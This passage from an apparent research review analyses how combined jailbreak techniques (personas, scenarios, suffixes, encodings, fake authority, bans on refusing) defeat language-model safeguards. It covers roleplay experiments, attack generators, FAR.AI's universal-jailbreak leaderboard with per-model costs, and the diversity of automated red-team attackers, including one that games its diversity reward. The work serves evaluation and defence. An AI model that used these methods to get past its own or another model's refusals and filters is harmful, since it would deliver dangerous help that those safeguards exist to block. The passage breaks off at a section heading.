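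The benign twins suggest another problem with the labels. In a later part of the study, which used two of the wrappers, the judges found harmful compliance in 32% to 43% of answers to *benign* requests when the scenario and suffix were present, depending on the model. The wrappers, which ask for an account of an attack, may draw out harmful material that wasn't in the request, or the judges may have been too ready to call such an account harmful. Either way, some of the 65.8% for that pair may have little to do with the harmful request, and the published interactions don't subtract that portion. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that nobody independently checked the benign twins, and that two of the AdvBench twins are defective.

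### Restoring refusal from inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models by comparing internal states for harmful requests with those for the benign twins. Under roleplay, the difference between the two at the words of the request kept about three quarters or more of its usual strength along the original direction on AdvBench. At the tokens just before the answer begins, it kept only 9% to 14% when roleplay had overcome a refusal, and 26% to 30% when the model still refused. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful, but this had less influence on how they began to answer.

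To test whether this weakening matters, they added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, in one layer at a time, without changing the prompt. In the best settings, the model refused every request that it had stopped refusing under roleplay. When they removed the difference from plain requests, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These experiments were exploratory because they used the same requests to build the edits and to test them.

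A later test used separate requests, though most had appeared in earlier analyses. In prompts with the suffix but no persona, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the models' internal states towards their average without the scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models. The equivalent edit for the suffix cut it by 11 to 35 points. With the persona present, the results were far less consistent. The scenario edit still cut harmful compliance by 68 points in Gemma but had no effect in Qwen3.

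Attention heads pass information between words in a prompt. In Llama, replacing the outputs of three heads with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of three heads had no comparable effect.

None of this is a ready-made defence, because the scenario edit raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Those refusals weren't always a loss. Under the military wrapper, Gemma's answers to benign requests were mostly incoherent, repetitive or off-topic before the edit. The edit raised the share with useful help from about 9% to over 40%, because many refusals came with useful alternatives.

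### What single and pairwise tests would have found

A team that tested the three parts separately would have noticed something, since each raised harmful compliance a little. But it would have badly underestimated the full wrapper. Pairs lead to the opposite error:

| Predicted harmful compliance with all three parts (actual: 80%) | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| From the plain request and single parts | 36% | 41% |
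| From the plain request, single parts and pairs | 118% | 95% |

Assuming no three-way interaction gives an impossible 118% on the percentage-point scale and a serious overestimate on the log-odds scale. Arif and colleagues warned that their method of predicting triples from pairs could fail in this situation.

The averages also show that some combinations worked where both of their parts failed. A case here is one request on one model with one wrapper. The scenario alone succeeded in 19.3% of cases and the suffix alone in 26.4%, which adds up to 45.7% even if those successes never overlapped. The pair succeeded in 65.8%, so in at least 20% of cases it worked where neither part did. Each case had only one answer per combination, and the doubts about the labels apply here too, but it was clearly common for a request to fail with each part alone and succeed with the pair. The averages don't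 show the same for the full wrapper, because the pairs succeeded often enough to account for all of its successes.

A covering array would have found the failure easily. With three on-off factors, the plain request and the three prompts that combine two factors are enough to cover every pair of settings. Three of these four tests each get harmful help at least half the time. This fits the rule from conventional software that failures rarely need more than a few factors.

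The same array is much worse for explaining the failure. Based on those four tests, the persona's estimated effect is an 11-point increase in harmful compliance. A different pairwise array, which tests each of the three parts alone and the full wrapper, gives an estimate of 26 points. Both arrays have 100% pairwise coverage, and the main effect calculated from all eight combinations is midway between the two estimates.

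It is still unclear how often a third technique changes the result for a pair, since this is one experiment with one kind of jailbreak on four smallish open models. Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote each persona, scenario and suffix to fit together, rather than picking independent primitives from a list, so the parts may well reinforce each other more than a persona and an unrelated cipher would. A suffix that contains a task, rules and a format could also count as several techniques in PIAtlas.

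### Do attack generators gain from combining?

Several groups have built programs that combine techniques automatically. Few of them tested whether combining techniques is what makes the attacks work, although the programs' success rates can give that impression.

In *CoP*, Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025) gave an attacking model seven rewriting principles and let it choose and combine them over up to 20 rounds. The attacks succeeded on 71% to 77% of 400 HarmBench requests against open models such as Llama 2 and Gemma. Among commercial models, they succeeded on 89% against GPT-4 Turbo and 78% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. On samples of 50 requests, the success rates were 60% against OpenAI's o1 and 38% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

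In a sample of successes across six models, the most common recipe was a single principle, expanding the text, which made up 12%. The same principle plus an inserted phrase made up 9.8%, and a recipe of three principles 5.7%. Xiong and colleagues read these shares as a ranking of effectiveness. But without the number of times the attacker tried each recipe, the shares may only reflect which recipes it tried most often. Some shares also rest on very few successes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% of 50 requests is 19 successes, so a recipe with a 10.5% share worked twice. A "single" principle also wasn't used alone, because the program had already rewritten the request as a jailbreak before applying any principle.

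OPTIMUS, by Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), is a larger study, but it scores the prompts rather than the target's answers. They applied each of 912 strategies from an existing jailbreak dataset to each of 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. The OPTIMUS score measures how close each prompt stays to the original request in meaning and how harmful it looks to a classifier, so a prompt that every model refuses could still score well. The study also doesn't separate the effect of a strategy that combines several tactics from the effects of the individual tactics.

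The idea predates both systems. In 2024, Doumbouya and colleagues released h4rm3l, a small programming language for building attacks from a fixed set of primitives, along with about 2,600 composed attacks. According to Hossain and colleagues, the release doesn't record which transformation of which request produced each prompt. Without that record, nobody can use the prompts to compare a composed attack with its parts on the same request.

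Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, come closest to a direct comparison. Their system gives an attacking model a harmful request along with either one or three tactics from a collection of 13,311. It either picks the texts at random or learns from earlier results which combinations to try. The table shows successes in 10,000 trials:

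| Target and method | One tactic | Three tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, random choice | 2,521 | 2,503 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, random choice | 1,830 | 1,771 |
| Mistral 7B, adaptive choice | 5,673 | 5,414 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive choice | 5,579 | 3,711 |

Choosing tactics well mattered far more than using more of them. With random selection, three tactics did no better than one, and the samples are large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about one percentage point. On Llama, the adaptive method did clearly worse with three tactics than with one. Its two Mistral runs used different settings, so they aren't a fair comparison.

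This doesn't contradict the roleplay experiment, because an average over random triples can hide pairs of tactics that work much better together and pairs that interfere with each other. The attacking model may also have ignored some tactics, since the published counts include every tactic it was told to use.

Whether one tactic or three ranks higher even depends on whether one counts successful attempts or distinct harmful requests. Against Llama, the adaptive method succeeded 5,579 times with one tactic, covering 1,900 different requests, and 3,711 times with three tactics, covering 2,725.

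The student challenge in *Guarding the Guardrails* doesn't show an obvious advantage for combinations either. Used alone, lexical triggers succeeded in 12 of 41 conversations (29%) and gradual poisoning of the conversation succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%), while the best combinations succeeded in roughly 30%. But a student whose first technique worked had no reason to add another, so combinations may have been used disproportionately on harder cases.

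### What counts as success for a stacked attack

Stacking techniques can make a model less likely to refuse but also less able to answer well, so the measured interaction depends on which of these effects the judge detects. In the roleplay experiment, persona + scenario and scenario + suffix had almost the same refusal rate, just under 24%, but scenario + suffix produced 15 points more harmful compliance.

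The gap can be far larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks on three open models under three judging methods. Translating requests into languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% when a program only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model followed StrongREJECT's stricter scoring instructions, which also take into account how specific and convincing an answer is. If a team added a persona to the translation, it could raise the ASR by at most four percentage points under the refusal-phrase check, so any interaction would look small or negative. The stricter judge would leave plenty of room for a large positive interaction to show.

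Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. A combined attack should therefore get as many attempts as its parts get in total. If a pair and each of its parts are run once, the parts have two chances to succeed and the pair has one. Refining only the pair biases the comparison in its favour.

Earlier work found that jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. In 2024, Souly and colleagues, who made StrongREJECT, reported that many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were worse than the model's normal ones. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues measured the loss for eight attacks and found that it ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, with the largest losses from attacks in which another model rewrites the request. The same year, Guo and colleagues found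 that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason poorly when they had to think in it.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026) shows that stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five benchmarks of harmless multiple-choice biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%.

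In the paper's catalogue, 17 of the 28 jailbreaks use at least two kinds of mechanism and five use three, so the results are mostly about combined techniques. The researchers didn't compare accuracy losses by number of mechanisms, but they found that jailbreaks that add more text to the prompt tend to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). This held separately for jailbreaks with and without ciphers. Length is only a crude proxy for complexity, since one elaborate cipher can add more text than three short techniques.

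If the loss carries over to harmful questions, a composite with the average loss on Haiku would have to get answers about 1.5 times as often as an attack with no loss (1 / (1 − 0.331)) to yield as many correct ones. On Opus 4.6, it would have to get answers about 1.08 times as often.

Jailbreaks still cause some loss of accuracy on difficult tasks. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. The researchers measured accuracy without regard to whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 don't defeat the filters that Anthropic now uses. The results therefore show how good an answer would be if the jailbreak got past the safeguards,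 and they cover only Claude models.

Much of the weaker models' loss came from failing to decode enciphered requests, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A combination that a red team records as useless on one model may therefore work unchanged on its successor, so the team has to rerun failed combinations whenever the model improves.

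## Tests of combined techniques on deployed models

Most experiments so far tried a few techniques on small open models. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran a broader test for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard. They built 1,500 attacks from 67 primitives and tried them on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, with the companies' own filters in place. Hundreds of attacks worked reliably on two of the models, and none did on the other two.

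### Sixty-seven primitives in four roles

Timm and colleagues sort the primitives by the job each one does in an attack:

| Role | Primitives | What it does | Number per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the forbidden request, for example as the missing part of a fictional technical document | Exactly one |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a persona, a false claim of authority or a ban on refusing | Any number |
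| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image | At most one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed extra message after the model's first answer | At most one |

The roles are practical rather than conceptual. A persona and a false claim of authority are both augmentations here, although they belong to different PIAtlas classes. The limit is one transform because models often can't read text that has gone through several.

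If "no transform" and "no follow-up" count as options, the roles allow 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 combinations, or about 6.1 billion. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants in the hundreds of millions, so their validity rules must exclude most of the combinations.

Most of the primitives come from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The team usually rewrote a public technique instead of copying the prompt, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. It doesn't claim the list is complete, and it left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive.

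Some primitives may not have run in their intended form. Some augmentations set up a persona in the system prompt or insert fake earlier turns, but Timm and colleagues say they sent each variant as a single user message, sometimes with a follow-up.

### Filtering 1,500 variants

The team drew 1,000 of the variants at random, but evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer wrote the other 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies. The red-teamer chose personas, encodings and follow-ups with a good track record and left out those that seemed weak, but did not tailor the variants to any model.

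The targets received up to 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, and half state a harmful aim openly. Running every variant on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model, so the team filtered the variants in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
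|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The filter treats each combination of variant, model and domain separately. A variant that passes all three stages has succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, which is what Timm and colleagues mean by a universal jailbreak.

The early stages save a lot of money and lose few good candidates. A variant that gets a passing score on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing at least four of the eight requests in the first stage.

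The stricter limitation is that a single variant has to work across the domain's requests to count as a universal jailbreak. If 72 variants each broke a different request, an attacker could get every answer in the domain, and the model would still have no universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that there may be too much focus on universal jailbreaks, since a very targeted one could also do a lot of harm. He still counts them because having to find a new jailbreak for every question deters many attackers.

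### Hundreds of jailbreaks, or none

These are the numbers of variants that were universal in at least one domain:

| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly an order of magnitude. After adjusting for the expert pool being half as large, the advantage per variant is about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini.

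The models rarely gave harmful help without a jailbreak. When the team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude on none.

The two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

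Biology was the best-protected domain. Google's system rejected nearly all of the plain biological requests before Gemini produced any answer, but almost none of the others. Gleave says this is because companies started with biology, where dangerous questions are also easier to separate from legitimate ones.

Anthropic's system rejected every plain request in all five domains at this early point. Many of the 1,500 attacks that Claude resisted may therefore have failed because the same filter recognised the request despite the disguise. If so, these results are much less informative than 1,500 independent tests, because many of the failed variants might work for an attacker who found a way around the filter.

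Strict filters can also catch harmless questions, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts how often a model answers harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

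### The evaluators set a higher bar than 75%

Three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance to the request, and at least 0.5 for the share of expected harmful details it contained.

FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the evaluators, then rechecked every disagreement. The evaluators counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. Since they err mostly on the strict side, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

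The misses also raise the 75% threshold. With the formula for a judge's errors from the first section, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to get an expected score of 75%. The same calculation gives very different thresholds by domain:

| Domain | Real jailbreaks missed | Failed attacks wrongly passed | True success rate needed for an expected score of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
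| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | Over 100% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | Over 100% |

At these error rates, a biological jailbreak that worked on every request would score 67% on average and have about an 8% chance of reaching 54 out of 72.

The true thresholds are probably lower than this. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, the labelled sample was chosen to include about as many accepted answers as rejected ones. A strong jailbreak produces mostly clear successes, so the evaluators would probably miss a smaller share of its successes. The ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 also show that passing was possible. Still, 20 of the 40 biological answers that the evaluators rejected were real jailbreaks, so the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than the lack in cyber.

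The evaluators' errors probably don't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The labelled sample included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers ultimately found no real jailbreaks among them.

None of the evaluators checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little, citing *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears in stronger models. But that paper tested only Claude models, and all the universal jailbreaks here were on Grok and Gemini.

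### What a jailbreak costs

The headline cost is the API spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This comes to $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the cost was $24 in cyber, Grok's weakest domain.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one. This attacker takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on up to 103. The sample of 103 is large enough to have an 80% chance of confirming a variant whose true success rate is 85%, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one at only 75%. The expected cost is

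cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (n / W) · R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a variant passes the first check, n is the number of variants and W is the number expected to pass both checks.

R corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. It depends on how many primitives the successful variants share, excluding any that all candidates share. Suppose ten equally good jailbreaks each contain four primitives, and any two of them share two. Each pair then contains six different primitives, so the overlap is 2/6, or ⅓. R is 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4, and the estimated cost is four times as high as for ten jailbreaks with nothing in common.

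| Cost of one universal jailbreak | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Cyber is the easiest domain in which to jailbreak Grok by the headline measure but the hardest of these four by the second, possibly because the second gives less weight to variants that barely pass and to those that share primitives. Whatever the reason, ranking a model's domains by these figures seems unwise. The ranking of the models is much more stable, and Grok stayed easier to jailbreak than Gemini at every setting the team tried.

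The published cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is "more than $14,200". When random search finds nothing, W would be zero and the cost infinite, so the team sets W to 3, the largest expected number still reasonably compatible with finding none. But the figure is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though API prices differ. Skipping the cheap first check also barely changes it, though doing so raises Gemini's median cost from $393 to $3,300. The figure therefore looks more like a common reporting limit than an estimate of the cost of breaking Claude or GPT.

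The limit also applies only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Someone with a better idea could spend far less.

### What 1,000 random variants cover

Timm and colleagues don't report t-way coverage, so the estimates below were calculated for this report from the size of the pool. They assume that every transform and follow-up, including "none", was equally likely and that the validity rules excluded no combination of them.

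Each core strategy appears in about 43.5 random variants. The chance that none of these uses a given transform is (17/18)^43.5, or about 8%, by the formula for combinations missed at random.

| Combination | Possible | Expected share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy and follow-up | 161 | 0.1% |
| Transform and follow-up | 126 | Under 0.1% |
| Core strategy and transform | 414 | 8% |
| Core strategy, transform and follow-up | 2,898 | 71% |

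Random search therefore covered pairs well, missing about 35 of the 414 combinations of core strategy and transform. A covering array could probably have included all of them with fewer than 1,000 variants, since the lower bound is 414. No design could have covered all 2,898 triples in the last row, because 1,000 variants can include at most 1,000 of them.

The result depends on how often the team drew "none" as the transform. If half of the variants had no transform, the share of real core–transform pairs missed would rise to about 27%.

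Augmentations add far more combinations. If each was equally likely to be on or off, the pool would cover nearly every combination of settings for any seven of them. But the average variant would then contain ten or eleven augmentations, and only about 1 in 100,000 variants would contain exactly one. Random search would have tested almost only prompts with many augmentations, so masking could easily have hidden simple composites that work.

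The design rules out 404 (18%) of the 2,211 possible pairs of the 67 primitives, because no variant can contain two core strategies, two transforms or two follow-ups.

Even the covered pairs received little testing. On average, each combination of core strategy and transform appeared in 2.4 variants with different augmentations, and each variant had eight chances per domain to pass the first stage. This is enough to notice a pair that nearly always works, but not to show that a pair is harmless.

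If 1,000 random draws contain no universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, since 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. Out of 10⁸ variants, anywhere from zero to about 300,000 could therefore be universal jailbreaks.

The expert's 500 failed attacks are probably better evidence of robustness than the 1,000 random ones. On Grok, the expert's variants were 12 times as likely to work as random ones, so working variants must be concentrated in a part of the space that random search rarely visits. Claude and GPT also withstood the attacks from that part, but this result can't be expressed as a percentage because the expert's variants aren't a random sample.

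### Did the expert find new weaknesses?

Timm and colleagues conclude, on limited evidence, that the expert's attacks were more effective versions of what random search had already found, rather than "qualitatively different vulnerabilities". If they are right, random search is enough to locate a model's weaknesses, and experts only show how severe those weaknesses are.

The main support is a rank correlation of 0.93 between the average success rates of random and expert variants. It is based on ten points, one for each of the five domains on each model, Grok and Gemini. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.98, and points from the same model aren't really independent.

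More seriously, the correlation shows where the models are weak but not which techniques exploit the weakness. Suppose random search succeeded only with fake documents and the expert only with personas. Both would do badly in biology, where filters block most requests, and better in the other domains. Both would also do better on Grok than on Gemini if Grok had weaker safeguards overall. The correlation would be high even though the two had found different vulnerabilities.

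Timm and colleagues also compare individual primitives. A primitive's marginal lift is the success rate of the random variants that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. The expert used five primitives much more often than random search did, and all five had a positive lift. Five that the expert left out had almost no lift or a negative one. This suggests that the expert's choices match the random-search results on which primitives are useful.

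But a lift is an average, so it can hide interactions. Suppose a cipher raises the success rate by 44 points with one core strategy and lowers it by 2 points with each of the other 22. Its average lift is zero, so an expert who relied on averages would leave out the cipher and miss one of the best combinations available.

Interactions between techniques are probably important, since almost none of the techniques work in isolation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of the interview. Many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more domains, while those from random search mostly worked in one. Gleave thinks people are better at recognising a pattern that generalises. The expert's jailbreaks may have worked in more domains because they were stronger, or because some of them exploited a more general weakness.

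FAR.AI could use its own data to test whether random search found the same weaknesses as the expert. If the pairs of primitives in the expert's jailbreaks also turn up unusually often in the 63 random successes on Grok, it did. The 18 random successes on Gemini are too few for much of this comparison. Removing one primitive at a time from the expert's jailbreaks would show which jailbreaks depend on a combination.

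### Jailbreaks that the pool did not find

A clean result on this test does not prove that a model has no universal jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. It worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's pool may not have contained the right attack.

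The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks, but this may be one of those the institute found.

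FAR.AI's launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. The associated Minimal Standard for Safeguards asks only that companies protect their models against known, easily accessible jailbreaks, using defences that competitors already run. The standard is therefore a low bar, and a developer whose model fails it could have fixed the problem.

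The excluded adaptive attacks probably account for much of the gap. When Cisco tested 15 closed models, Claude Opus 4.5's ASR rose from 2% with single messages to 11% with iterative attacks over several turns, and GPT-5.4's rose from 3% to 25%. However, all three of Amazon's Nova models had lower ASRs under the iterative attacks.

### Leaderboards before and after

For the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the French company PRISM Eval published an earlier leaderboard based on primitives. Its technical report, *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025), describes an automated attacker that combines primitives and adjusts its choices to the target's responses. The attacker eventually achieved an ASR of 100% on 37 of 41 models.

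Nearly every model failed, so PRISM Eval ranked them by the average number of attempts needed to elicit a harmful behaviour, which varied more than 300-fold. Counting attempts is a better use of an adaptive attacker than recording a pass or fail, and it resembles FAR.AI's cost estimates. The two leaderboards still measure different things. PRISM Eval's attacker could keep changing its prompt until it got one harmful answer, while FAR.AI required the same fixed variant to work on three quarters of a domain, so a model could easily fail PRISM Eval's test and pass FAR.AI's.

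PRISM Eval also estimated which primitives work best for each type of harm. But an adaptive attacker tends to reuse what has worked, so it tests some primitives much more than others. This makes FAR.AI's random pool better for comparing primitives, although PRISM Eval's search is better for finding out whether a model can be broken at all.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These per-attempt rates come from a private set of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show whether FAR.AI's pool contains a universal jailbreak for either model.

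## Scoring automated attackers by the techniques they cover

Automated attackers that adapt to their target tend to reuse whatever worked last time, so they often resemble the invented Team A, which had a high ASR but only one technique. Some researchers therefore score them by how many techniques they succeed with as well as how often they succeed.

### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, built variety into the search. It used a grid with one axis for the kind of harm and one for the attack style, such as slang or role play. The goal was to fill every cell with a working prompt by altering existing prompts and keeping the better ones. Prompts were compared only within their own cell, so a strong role-play attack could not replace a weaker one in slang.

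*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue et al., 2025) uses a similar grid to train language models that write attacks. The method rewards the models for producing the requested harm in the requested style, and it divides the work among several specialised attackers. Coverage of the grid was about 28% better than with earlier training methods.

The grid has 14 kinds of harm, so an attacker that uses only role play can fill 14 cells. To find out how many techniques work, a team should also count the styles with at least one filled cell.

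### Why rewarding success narrows the search

Many trained attackers have no grid and earn a reward only when an attack succeeds. Suppose such an attacker can use a persona, which works 50% of the time, or a cipher, which works 40% of the time. If it uses the persona in a share p of its attacks, its expected reward is

0.5p + 0.4(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is to give up the cipher altogether, even though it works nearly as well and exposes a different weakness.

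This can happen quickly. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies a technique's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. From an even split, the persona's share reaches 90% after ten updates and 99% after twenty, because (0.5/0.4)^20 ≈ 87. By then the attacker rarely tries the cipher, so it would be slow to detect any improvement in the cipher's success rate.

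In November 2026, Tava measured this kind of narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, got a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After every two attacker updates, the defender, Phi-4-mini, trained on attacks that had just worked. Tava repeated the experiment three times, with 24 attacker updates in each run.

The diversity score was the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together. By the final check, the score had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The attacker's first attempt beat the original defender on at most 4% of test requests at first, and on between 58% and 85% by the end.

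In two of the runs, the attackers' diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling. Part of the later loss of diversity reflects the attacks' growing length, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the final diversity scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

Tava stopped training after seeing low scores in all three runs, and stopping at that point may exaggerate the loss. No run rewarded variety or kept the defender fixed, so the study shows that an attacker rewarded only for success came to use a narrower range of techniques, but not that the reward caused this.

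Embedding distance is also a poor guide to how many techniques an attacker uses. At the end of training, one attacker got 79% of its successes from hypothetical framing, such as fiction or thought experiments. Another spread its successes over four main families of technique, none accounting for more than 32%. Their diversity scores were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62.

### The effective number of strategies

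A score based on entropy would distinguish these two attackers. If a share pᵢ of the attacks uses tactic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the effective number of strategies is 2^H. An attacker that uses n tactics equally often scores exactly n, and favouring some of them lowers the score.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used this score to compare two ways of training an attacker. In self-play, one model learned to attack and defend at the same time. In the other method, the attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o then assigned each of roughly 250 attacks per method to one of 35 published tactics. The self-play attacker's entropy works out as follows:

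| Main tactic | Share of attacks | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down the request | 29.8% | 0.52 |
| Adding a detailed context | 27.6% | 0.51 |
| Implying the harm | 24.4% | 0.50 |
| Giving a moral justification | 10.7% | 0.35 |
| Using coded language | 6.7% | 0.26 |
| Anything else | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | 2.20 |

An entropy of 2.20 bits gives an effective number of 2^2.20, or about 4.6 techniques. The attacker trained against a fixed defender added a detailed context in 86.3% of its attacks. Its entropy was 0.90 bits, which gives an effective number of about 1.9 techniques.

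Exercised coverage would not have shown this difference. The published entropy implies that the attacker with 1.9 effective strategies used at least seven tactics, most of them very rarely, while the self-play attacker used six or seven.

The score is also seriously limited here because Liu and colleagues counted failed attacks as well as successful ones. An attacker that tried all 35 tactics equally often and never succeeded would get a perfect score of 35.

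When the same formula is applied only to the successful attacks in Tava's three runs together, the effective number of families falls from 3.8 in the first three updates to 3.0 in the last three. This loss of about 20% is much smaller than the loss in embedding distance. The defender changed during training in both studies, so a changing defender evidently doesn't guarantee that the attacker keeps its variety.

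### How OpenAI and Google encourage variety

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test and train its models. They want it to produce many types of attack, even for the same goal, so that a defender can train against it for a long time without needing many specialised attackers. However, they describe a reward for succeeding with a valid attack and no separate bonus for using a new technique.

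In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. To encourage more varied attacks, OpenAI then trained it against many defenders that were robust to different attacks. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its particular weakness.

Wallace and colleagues judged the diversity of attacks mostly by reading them. As a further check, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The replayed attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker adapted to each target. It did not necessarily use different techniques, though, since one persona might need different wording for different models.

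Google DeepMind rewards variety more directly, according to Damianakis and Psounis. They report that its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes an automated attacker rewarded for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. The company has not published its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the search was.

An attacker can also game a diversity reward. Earlier research found that an attacker called RL-Hammer could raise embedding-based diversity by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant prefixes. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a score based on named techniques is harder to game because such edits leave the technique unchanged. This is true of capital letters, but an attacker could still add a false deadline to an attack that would have worked anyway and get credit for urgency.

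### AutoPI's sweep through the list

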